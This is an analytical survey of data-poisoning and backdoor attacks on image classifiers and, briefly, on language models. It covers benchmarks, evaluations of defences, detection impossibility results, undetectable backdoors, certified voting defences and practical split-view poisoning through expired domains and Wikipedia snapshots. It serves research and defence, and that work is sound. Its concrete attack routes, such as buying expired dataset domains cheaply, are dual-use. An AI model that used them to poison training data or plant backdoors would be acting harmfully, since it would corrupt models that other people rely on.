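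EPA is much better at separating the extremes than at ranking ordinary pictures. For 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.14 for gradient matching, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. EPA did not work at all on TinyImageNet. In one set of attacks there, gradient matching succeeded 66 per cent of the time on pictures with a high EPA and 25 per cent on those with a low one, although a high EPA is supposed to predict a lower success rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training pictures.

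EPA also ignores which wrong label the attacker wants. For that, they measure how far a single training step towards the attacker's label has to go before a clean network with weights $\theta$ gives it:

$$\delta=\min\Big\{\eta>0:\ F\big(x^t,\ \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}})\big)\ \text{predicts}\ y^{\text{adv}}\Big\}.$$

Computing this "poisoning distance" for all nine wrong classes takes about a second and requires only the trained weights. For ships, the average distance was smaller for the wrong class that was easiest to induce (0.085) than for the hardest (0.119), as expected. For horses, the order was reversed, so the distance is only a rough guide to how easily a wrong class can be induced.

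### Hard targets or easy ones?

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should test attacks on the hardest targets, because security is about the worst case and an attack that works only on easy pictures does not reflect the real threat. This test makes sense when the attacker cannot choose the target. For example, someone who needs one particular bag to pass a scanner has to use the picture the scanner takes, however hard it is to poison.

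For a defender, though, the worst case is an attacker who can pick the easiest target, such as someone who wants to get any one of a hundred prohibited pictures past a filter. With a budget of 0.1 per cent, or 50 pictures, gradient matching succeeded 70 per cent of the time on ten targets with a low EPA. On ten targets with a high EPA, it needed a budget of 1.5 per cent, or 750 pictures, to reach the same rate, and at 5 per cent the rate was still only 72.5 per cent.

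Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could help attackers, but consider the added risk small because an attacker could always find easy targets by running many attacks. However, each attack from scratch took them up to 100 minutes, so a quick way to rank candidates would save an attacker a lot of work.

Experiments should therefore use hard targets to measure how powerful an attack is and easy targets to measure how exposed a system is. A defence has to protect easy targets as well, since many attacks on hard ones may fail even without it. A defender can also use the same ranking to decide which pictures to inspect or protect first, if they have those pictures before the attack.

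### The same defences against many backdoors

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested backdoor attacks under common conditions, as the 2021 benchmark had done mainly for targeted attacks. It paired 12 attacks with 16 defences on four datasets and four architectures, with 0.1 to 10 per cent of the training data poisoned. It reports 11,492 evaluations, about three quarters of the possible combinations.

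To compare defences with a single number, they use the defence effectiveness rate,

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{accuracy}})+1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If it cuts the attack from 100 per cent to zero at no cost in accuracy, it scores 1. If it stops the attack but also cuts accuracy from 93 to 10 per cent, it scores 0.585, so a score slightly above 0.5 can come from a mild defence or from a ruined classifier.

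Most defences removed BadNets easily. Blended triggers, which are just as old, withstood most defences on all four datasets, so beating BadNets alone is weak evidence that a new defence works. Most defences also scored much lower on TinyImageNet than on the three easier datasets. Even when a defence disabled the backdoor, the network sometimes still mislabelled triggered pictures, and this problem grew with the number of classes.

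The effect of changing the amount of poison depended on the defence. With activation clustering, spectral signatures and other methods that filter the training data, attacks usually became more successful as more poison was added. A larger group of poisons is easier to find, but a filter that catches 90 per cent of them still leaves 500 out of 5,000, compared with 5 out of 50.

Against methods that fine-tune the network on clean pictures, the attack success rate first rose as more of the data was poisoned, then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined this in a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10. With 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the network classified 99 per cent of the fine-tuning pictures correctly before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning hardly changed its weights. With 10 per cent poisoned, it classified only 92 per cent correctly, and fine-tuning changed the weights much more.

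This example may have a simpler explanation. A label-consistent attack poisons only the target class, so poisoning 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 means poisoning every image in that class. Tsipras and colleagues found that a network trained this way fails on all clean pictures of the class, and those pictures would make up about a tenth of the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning then has to teach the network what the class looks like without the trigger. Under either explanation, a defence tested only at a high poison rate may look better than it would against an attacker who poisons fewer images.

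### How designers test their defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed how 183 papers on backdoor defences tested their methods. Most of the papers came from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025.

- More than 73 per cent used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent used ImageNet.
- None of the five most common test attacks was newer than 2021. Most kept the trigger visible and changed the labels.
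- About 58 per cent considered an adaptive attacker. This is higher than the review's introduction suggests, where the researchers write that defences "almost never" face one.
- Only about 5 per cent reported how long the defence took to run, and most did not discuss what it does to a clean model.

Abad and colleagues then re-ran 15 of the defences (16 according to the abstract) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using four architectures, five attacks and the default settings in each defence's published code. The table shows results with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, averaged over architectures and attacks. NAD fine-tunes the network on clean pictures with a second network as a guide. Trap and Replace tries to confine the backdoor to a small part of the network and then replaces that part.

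| Defence | CIFAR-100, attack success | CIFAR-100, accuracy | ImageNet, attack success | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 63.5% | 57.9% | 84.6% | 16.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 84.7% | 19.6% |
| NAD | 33.2% | 64.5% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1% | 55.2% | 2.9% | 14.6% |
| Meta-Sift | 22.7% | 12.3% | 0.2% | 70.8% |

Clean networks with no defence averaged 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69 per cent on ImageNet. Meta-Sift was the only defence that stopped the attacks on ImageNet and left a usable classifier. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced accuracy to about 12 per cent, even without poison, probably because its default settings do not suit that dataset. Abad and colleagues accept that default settings may have made several defences look worse than they are. Their results show what a user can expect without tuning, which is useful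 because someone facing an unknown attack has little basis for choosing better settings.

The row for NAD shows why an attack success rate can't be interpreted without the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.1 per cent on ImageNet is what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give, and the attack "success rate" was 50 per cent even when nobody had poisoned the data. These networks probably gave the same answer for every image, and in half of the cases that answer happened to be the attacker's class.

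A smaller experiment tested Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks on several architectures but missed Narcissus, the attack with correct labels and a computed trigger. The Neural Cleanse results agree with Arazzi and Nocera's.

Results also varied between identical experiments. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half.

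### What a fair test has to fix and report

A fair comparison of attacks needs the same training pictures, perturbation bound, optimiser, augmentation, number of epochs, targets and knowledge of the victim's network. Researchers should pick the targets at random or by a stated measure of difficulty. They should give the poison budget as a number of pictures, a share of the training set and a share of the affected class. Five hundred poisons are 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 and 10 per cent of one of its classes, but as many pictures as a whole class of TinyImageNet.

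Each run of a targeted attack either succeeds or fails, so it takes many runs to estimate the success rate precisely. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with 8 runs, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100. Many of the gaps between published attacks are smaller than that. More runs take a lot of computing time when each requires a new network, and the experiments by Abad and colleagues took over 170 days of it. It would often be better to test fewer combinations and repeat each one more times.

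Tests of defences also need controls. These include an undefended network trained with the same settings, since a change of optimiser alone can stop an attack, and a defended network trained on clean data, to measure how much the defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Researchers testing a filter should also compare it with deleting the same number of pictures at random. Separate results for each network and poison rate are more useful than one average, because a defence can work when 10 per cent of the data is poisoned and fail at 1 per cent.

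Testing under fixed conditions cannot replace testing with an adaptive attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues require anyone who wants a place on the leaderboard to publish their poisoned images, so that others can check the score. Those images are not adapted to defences invented later. Researchers therefore need to test a new defence on the standard poisons, for comparison with other work, and also on new ones computed specifically to defeat it. They should put as much effort into tuning the older defences as the new one.

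## What has been proved about detection and guaranteed resistance

Experiments can test a detector only against known attacks. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but it may mean little where those assumptions fail. Researchers have proved limits on what detectors can do, as well as guarantees that a small amount of poison cannot change a particular prediction.

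### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, rejecting adversarial examples is almost as hard as classifying them correctly, even though rejecting them seems easier.

A detector is robust for a picture $x$ at a bound of 8 if it accepts $x$ with the right label and, for every altered version within that bound, either rejects it or gives the right label. From such a detector, one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust for $x$ at a bound of 4.

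The classifier receives a picture $\hat x$ in which the attacker has changed each pixel value by at most 4. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, it searches all pictures within 4 of $\hat x$ until it finds one, $x'$, that the detector accepts, and uses that label. The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is within 4 of $\hat x$. The label is also correct, because

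$$\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\|x'-\hat x\|_\infty+\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le 4+4=8,$$

and the detector never accepts a picture within 8 of $x$ with a wrong label. Error-correcting codes follow the same logic: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Nobody could run this classifier, since a CIFAR-10 picture has up to $9^{3072}$, or about $10^{2931}$, neighbours to search, but the theorem is useful for judging claims about detectors. Tramèr used it to convert the published results of 14 detectors into the classifiers they imply. One detector's results implied 75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes with a length of up to 2.9. If that were right, a slow classifier could reach 75 per cent against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the state of the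 art, including those for feature squeezing on ImageNet (67 per cent, compared with 54). Most of the results came from attacks that ignored the detector.

A claim can pass this check and still be false. One of the two detectors that passed was the noise test whose detection rate later fell to zero under an adaptive attack.

The argument also relies on the unproved assumption that extra computing time at prediction does not make classifiers much more robust. Some evidence supports this. Adversarially trained networks can already classify all their CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly under attack but do much worse on new pictures, which suggests they lack data rather than computing power. Defences with proven accuracy also fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 per cent at a bound of 4, and one detector had 37 per cent at a bound of 8.

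The theorem does not rule out useful detectors. It does not cover adversarial patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of adjacent pixels they change, and this measure does not obey the inequality above. The theorem also concerns a single picture shown to a trained classifier, so it sets no limit on a defender who compares thousands of training pictures.

### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

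For training data, the main negative result is an argument by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things with hats as cats. Some triggers exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals shifts predictions towards "deer".

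Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They support this with examples rather than a formal impossibility theorem. Suppose one collection of pictures happens to contain many cats in hats, and an attacker deliberately produces an identical one. A detector that sees only the pictures and labels must give the same result for both, so it either flags the innocent collection or misses the attack.

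Every detector therefore depends on an assumption. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that poisons separate from clean pictures in feature space, and Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average output on pictures with a certain feature, after training on exactly $k$ other pictures that have it. The feature's strength is

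$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

or how much one more example helps. This ties the assumption to the attack's success, because a backdoor works only if the poisons raise $g$ a great deal.

They prove that the poisoned pictures are the unique solution to an optimisation problem if the trigger is stronger than every other equally common feature by a sufficient margin, and if a linear formula predicts the effect of each training picture accurately enough. Solving the problem exactly takes too long, so their detector uses an approximate search that the proof does not cover. In eight tests on CIFAR-10, they deleted the 10 or 20 per cent of pictures with the highest scores from the detector. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from as little as 11 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent in every test, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

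Each test required training 100,000 networks on random samples of the dataset. In one test the assumption failed at first, because a random half of the dataset already contained so many poisons that one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, although the backdoor worked very well. Training on random samples of 30 per cent of the dataset solved the problem.

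Detection may still work despite these results, because a defender may have information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied each picture or what an earlier copy looked like. A defender may also want to know about natural triggers like the tennis ball, since an attacker could use them too.

### Undetectable backdoors in a finished model

A stronger result holds for an attacker who trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to change any decision later by slightly altering an application, without the bank noticing.

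The first method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and reverses the decision if it finds one. Someone who can only query the classifier would have to forge a signature to find even one input that it classifies differently from the original. Seeing other people's altered applications does not help them make a new one. The method works with any classifier, but an inspector who can read the program might notice the extra component.

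Their second method withstands such an inspection for models that use random Fourier features, a technique that passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and trains only a final layer on the results. The company uses the agreed training data and procedure but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Even with the weights, the data and the random numbers, an inspector cannot efficiently tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones if a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer.

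This also limits efforts to certify that a finished classifier resists adversarial examples. Even if normal training produced a perfectly robust classifier, an undetectable backdoor could give every input an adversarial example. The backdoored classifier would almost always pass any efficient check that the honestly trained one passes.

These proofs do not cover an attacker who only contributes altered pictures. Goldwasser and colleagues think that data poisoning would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures. That view looks less secure now that attacks such as Adaptive-Blend reduce the traces that spectral signatures detect, but evading known detectors is a much weaker property than being provably undetectable. The second method also does not extend to the deep networks used in most of the experiments described so far.

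Its backdoor may also give the attacker little advantage. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), someone without the secret key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The paper claims that the key to its own backdoor gives a provably enormous advantage. It also describes later work that hides backdoors from inspectors in a wider class of networks, but relies on a method of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use.

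A client can try to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. The client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company followed the procedure, though producing the proof takes much more computation than the training. Adding random noise to each input can also disable a backdoor, but only if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. Further training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoor can survive it.

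### Separate models that vote

A defender can also limit the effect of poison without detecting it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into $k$ separate groups, trains one network on each and combines their predictions by vote. The sum of a picture's pixel values determines its group, so adding or removing one picture doesn't move any other and can change only one network's vote.

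Suppose there are 250 groups, and 150 networks classify a picture as a dog, 70 as a bird and 30 as something else. The most damage that one inserted or deleted training picture can do is to turn a vote for "dog" into a vote for "bird", which reduces the lead of 80 by two. After 40 such changes, the vote is tied at 110 each. In general, if $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the result cannot change with up to

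$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions and deletions. The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class has a lower number and 0 otherwise, because the lower number wins a tie. The guarantee in the example is thus 40 if "dog" has the lower number and 39 if "bird" does.

Altering a picture counts as deleting the old version and inserting a new one, possibly in a different group. The guarantee therefore covers about 20 altered pictures, no matter how much the attacker changes them or what labels they get.

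The defender can compute this number from the received training data, even if it has been poisoned. If up to 40 changes to that data cannot alter the prediction, then undoing up to 40 changes an attacker has already made cannot alter it either. The prediction is therefore the one the clean data would have produced, though it may still be wrong.

The guarantee lowers accuracy considerably because each network trains on few pictures. With 250 groups, each network trains on about 200 CIFAR-10 pictures and is right only 35 per cent of the time. Levine and Feizi report that the vote is right 70.2 per cent of the time with 50 groups, 55.7 per cent with 250 and 44.5 per cent with 1,000. An ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95 per cent, although some of that gap comes from its more modern architecture.

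Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, improved the guarantee by letting the groups overlap. (This is not the Wang behind the density-aware backdoor.) They divide the data into smaller parts, train $d$ times as many networks, and give each part to $d$ of them. Suppose that 16 networks see a certain part, and 10 of them vote "dog", 4 "bird" and 2 something else. A poison in that part meant to change the prediction to "bird" gains nothing from the four networks that already vote that way. In the worst case it reduces the lead of "dog" over "bird" by $1+\tfrac{10}{16}-\tfrac{4}{16}=1.375$ votes, after dividing by 16 to compare with the original method, which has to assume a reduction of 2.

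The table shows their CIFAR-10 results. The last two columns give the share of test pictures that the vote is guaranteed to classify correctly despite the stated number of insertions and deletions.

| Method | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Up to 10 changes | Up to 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Overlapping groups | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
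| Separate groups | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Overlapping groups | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% |

Altering one picture counts as two changes, so ten changes are only five altered pictures, or 0.01 per cent of CIFAR-10. The standard benchmark for gradient matching alters 500 pictures, which is 1,000 changes. The guarantee from separate groups can never exceed half the number of groups, so covering this attack would take at least 2,000 groups of about 25 pictures each. In practice, the vote may well resist larger attacks than the proof covers.

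The figures are also slightly pessimistic, because they are calculated as if the attacker could spend the whole budget separately on each test picture. One set of poisons usually cannot overturn all the vulnerable predictions at once. For a single change and 50 separate groups, Wang and colleagues found a guaranteed accuracy of 68.8 per cent when they considered the whole test set together, compared with 67.9 per cent when they counted pictures individually.

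The guarantee is much better if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Every network can then learn features from all the pictures without their labels, and needs only its own group's labels. With 1,000 groups, this version was 89.0 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, and Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test pictures against 392 changed labels. The guarantee does not cover computed perturbations, because they alter the pictures the networks learn features from.

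Voting can also protect against backdoors, but according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), only if the trigger would not fool a classifier trained without poisoned data. If the trigger also works as an adversarial example, the vote may be wrong even when it is stable.

Better ways of counting votes may not improve the guarantee much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a classifier needs $n$ clean pictures to make accurate predictions, a dataset of $N$ pictures can tolerate a number of poisons roughly proportional to $N/n$, whatever the defence. This has not been proved in general, but if it is true, voting is already optimal up to a constant factor, and the best way to improve the guarantee is to find networks that learn from fewer pictures.

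### Guarantees for small changes to pictures

Voting treats a faintly perturbed picture the same as one the attacker has replaced entirely. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) instead sets separate limits on how many training pictures the attacker can alter and on how much each picture, each label and the test picture can change. The defender trains many networks on random samples of the data, with random noise added, and averages their predictions. An $f$-divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The framework uses it to bound how much the attacker can change the distribution of these noisy samples, and therefore the average prediction.

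The simplest such measure is total variation, the most the attack can change the probability of any event. If the average prediction is 80 per cent "dog" and 15 per cent "bird", "dog" remains the top prediction as long as the total variation is below 32.5 percentage points.

Assume that each network trains on 500 pictures drawn at random from 50,000. Without noise, the attack matters only if the sample contains an altered picture, and with 39 altered pictures that happens 32 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore covers 39 pictures. Now add enough noise that the total variation between an altered picture and its original is only 0.3. If there are $m$ altered pictures, the total variation for the whole sample is at most

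$$0.3\times\frac{500}{50{,}000}\times m=0.003\,m,$$

so the guarantee covers 108 pictures. This assumes that noise leaves the prediction at 80 per cent, but in practice it would probably make the networks less accurate.

Rose and Oprea say their certificates are the first for random samples with Laplace, Gaussian or uniform noise against attackers who face general limits on pixel changes. An earlier method added noise to the entire training set. Levine and Feizi point out that its largest guarantee on two classes of handwritten digits covered a change of only 2 pixels in length, measured across all 13,007 training pictures together.

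### Following the poison through training

Voting and noise both change how the defender trains the classifier. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead analyses ordinary training with gradient descent or related optimisers. At each training step, the analysis computes a range for every weight that contains all the values an attacker could produce within the budget. If every combination of final weights in these ranges gives a picture the same label, no permitted attack can change that label. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends this approach to differential privacy and to unlearning, the removal of a training example's influence from a model.

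The ranges can grow quickly, however. Suppose that training limits each picture's gradient to a length of 1 and uses batches of 100 with a step size of 0.1, and that the attacker can replace one picture per batch. Each replacement can shift the average gradient by up to 0.02 and a weight by up to 0.002. Over 1,000 steps, these shifts alone can move a weight by up to 2 in either direction. Shifted weights also change the gradients of clean pictures, and the analysis must allow for this, which can widen the ranges further. When the analysis fails to give a guarantee, the reason may therefore be that its ranges are too wide, not that a real attack exists.

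### The minimum amount of poison

Another kind of proof gives the minimum amount of poison an attacker needs. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated why availability attacks with small budgets do so little damage. An earlier attack that added 3 per cent poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 5.5 points. Directly overwriting a network's weights does far more damage for a similar amount of change, so either the poisons were badly chosen or poisoning could not produce some weights.

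Training can settle at the weights $w$ only if the gradients there cancel out. Let $r$ be the number of poisons per clean picture, and let $g_{\text{clean}}$ and $g_{\text{poison}}$ be the average gradients of the two groups at $w$. The attacker then needs

$$g_{\text{clean}}+r\,g_{\text{poison}}=0 .$$

In logistic regression, which is a linear classifier for two classes, a poison can push along the direction of $w$ with a strength of at most about 0.278. If the attacker makes the poison more extreme, the classifier becomes so confident about its label that the gradient shrinks again. When the clean pictures push the other way, this gives a minimum budget:

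$$r\ \ge\ \frac{w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{0.278}.$$

If $w\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.0139, for example, the attacker needs at least 5 poisons for every 100 clean pictures, however they design them. Least-squares regression has no such minimum when input values are unlimited, because a single extreme data point can then have an arbitrarily large gradient, but real pixel values are limited. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) had already given upper and lower bounds on the number of poisons needed to reach a chosen model.

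The bound applies to one set of weights. An attacker who only wants a bird classified as a dog can use any weights that have this effect, and some may need much less poison. Xu and colleagues nevertheless use the bound to compare how hard it is to poison different CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they apply it to the weights reached by moving a clean network's weights by the poisoning distance described earlier. This can help rank targets, but it does not guarantee that an attack with less poison than the bound will fail.

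Without choosing the weights in advance, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, ask how many training labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier can fit all the labels and give the test picture the attacker's class. They prove that finding this number exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

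They therefore compute a lower and an upper limit. To get the lower limit, they divide the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum number of label changes for each part and add the results. The total cannot exceed the true number, because any solution for the whole dataset also solves every part. In a collection of handwritten digits, changing two labels among thousands was enough to allow a classifier that reads a certain 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average number of changes needed was as low as 3 per cent of the labels.

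Their definition requires the classifier to fit every training label, which real linear classifiers often fail to do. A classifier that already makes mistakes on its training data might misclassify the test picture after fewer changes than the lower limit, or after none. Making the minimum number of changes also does not guarantee success, because even when a suitable classifier exists, the victim's training may settle on a different one.

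## Evidence from deployed systems, data collection and practitioners

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the poisoned pictures to the training set and trained the victim network themselves. A real attacker has to get pictures into somebody else's collection and usually doesn't know how the victim will train. Researchers have tested each of these steps on real systems, but there is much less evidence about whether anyone has carried out a complete attack.

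### Poisoning a commercial training service

Google's Cloud AutoML let customers upload labelled pictures and get back a trained classifier. It hid the architecture and the training settings, so an attacker had to compute the poisons on a surrogate network.

Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on the service in 2020. They used a small residual network to compute alterations to pictures of dogs in CIFAR-10, uploaded the altered dataset, and trained 20 models, two for each of ten target birds. With 0.5 per cent of the training set poisoned (250 pictures), more than 15 per cent of the models, or only about four, labelled the target bird a dog. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed.

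Geiping and colleagues tried gradient matching on the same service with ImageNet, attacking one target image and training five models. The attacker's class was among the five most probable classes in all five models, but it came first in only one. The usual definition of success requires it to come first, so the success rate was 20 per cent. With only five runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 70 per cent.

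The conditions also favoured the attacker. The perturbation bound was 32, four times the usual 8. The poisons made up 0.1 per cent of the training set, or about 1,300 images, so the attacker had to control nearly all of one ImageNet class.

Both groups uploaded the poisoned datasets themselves. Their results show that poisons can sometimes work when the attacker does not know the training procedure, but they do not show that an outsider could get poisons into the data.

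### Buying part of a dataset

Many of the largest image collections are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the pictures from the original websites. The picture at an address can change after the maintainer has indexed it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, use the term split-view poisoning for attacks that exploit this, because the maintainer and the later user see different pictures.

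The easiest way to change the pictures is to buy the website's domain name, which anyone can register once its owner stops paying for it and it expires. The new owner can serve any picture to everyone who later downloads the dataset, but can't change the captions, which are fixed in the published list.

In May and again in August 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They then ranked the domains by pictures per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. The table shows six of the datasets, with minimum shares in the last column.

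| Dataset | Released | Pictures listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |

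(The paper's text gives a range of 0.02 to 0.79 per cent for the last column, which does not match its own table.)

Older datasets have more expired domains, but newer ones are so large that even a tiny share is many pictures. Spending $1,000 on expired domains would give an attacker control of about 190 pictures in PubFig and about 200,000 in LAION-400M. Controlling 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would cost $60. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that an attacker could already buy control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000, because domains had expired during the almost year-long collection.

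The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the purchase. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's addresses on the purchased domains and those addresses made up at least half of the visitor's requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned only an error message, so they poisoned nobody's data. The logs do not show how many of these downloads were used to train a deployed classifier.

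A second attack works on collections that copy a website at known times. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the copying program would reach a given article. An attacker who edits the article just before then has a good chance of getting the edit into the snapshot before a volunteer reverses it. The researchers estimated, without accounting for editing limits or bans, that such edits could reach 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. The main risk is to language models, although some image collections also take pictures from Wikipedia.

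### Poisoning without a computed perturbation

Carlini and colleagues then tested whether an attacker who controls pictures but not captions can still poison a model. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify one photograph of a bird as a basketball. The attacker finds domains for sale that hosted pictures with captions mentioning basketballs, buys them, and puts the bird photograph at those pictures' addresses. Anyone who compared the pictures with the captions would notice, but nobody does this for 400 million pictures, so the attacker does not need to compute a perturbation.

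The researchers simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only captions on domains that they could have bought for a total of $1,000. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, and trained a CLIP-style model. The attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time, which may mean only six successes out of ten, because they trained one model and chose ten target classes. A similar attack made a safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

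This is good evidence that someone could poison a model trained on unchecked web data. It is weaker evidence of a threat from the faint perturbations that most of the laboratory attacks compute, because those matter mainly when somebody checks the labels. An attacker couldn't poison a dataset of medical scans that hospital staff collect and label by buying expired domains, and would instead need access to the hospital's data or to one of its suppliers.

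### Does a larger dataset need more poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If image models behave the same way, attacks should need a smaller share of poisoned data as datasets grow.

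Image studies only partly support this. When Carlini and Terzis targeted single pictures, three poisons among 3 million captioned pictures succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and 15 among 15 million succeeded 20 per cent of the time. They concluded that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. But if only the number of poisons mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as three. The two datasets differ in other ways, and each success rate was estimated from 32 models, so chance could explain part of the gap.

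The LAION-400M experiment used 1,000 poisons and succeeded 60 per cent of the time, which is also no evidence that three would have been enough. These studies all used false captions. The closest evidence for computed perturbations is the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, in which success rates followed no consistent trend as the dataset grew and the poisoned share stayed at 1 per cent. Poisoning a very small share of a large image collection can clearly be dangerous, but nobody has shown that the number of poisoned pictures needed stays constant as the collection grows.

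### Checking that a picture has not changed

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if even one pixel value changes. The user's download program recomputes the hash and discards any picture whose hash does not match.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added such hashes, including CC3M and LAION-400M. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Hashes help only if download programs check them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them.

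Checking each picture against its original hash also discards many harmless pictures, because websites resize, crop and recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 1.8 million available pictures, probably almost all of them harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can compute a poisoned picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

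Even a perfect hash check shows only that a picture is the one the maintainer indexed. It therefore catches pictures that an attacker replaces after indexing, but not pictures that were already poisoned when they were indexed.

### Looking for attacks that have already happened

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched for one by looking for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. For every domain that hosted more than ten pictures in CC3M, they compared the current pictures with the originals. One domain had changed in this way, but its new owner was a speculator who served an advertisement in place of every picture.

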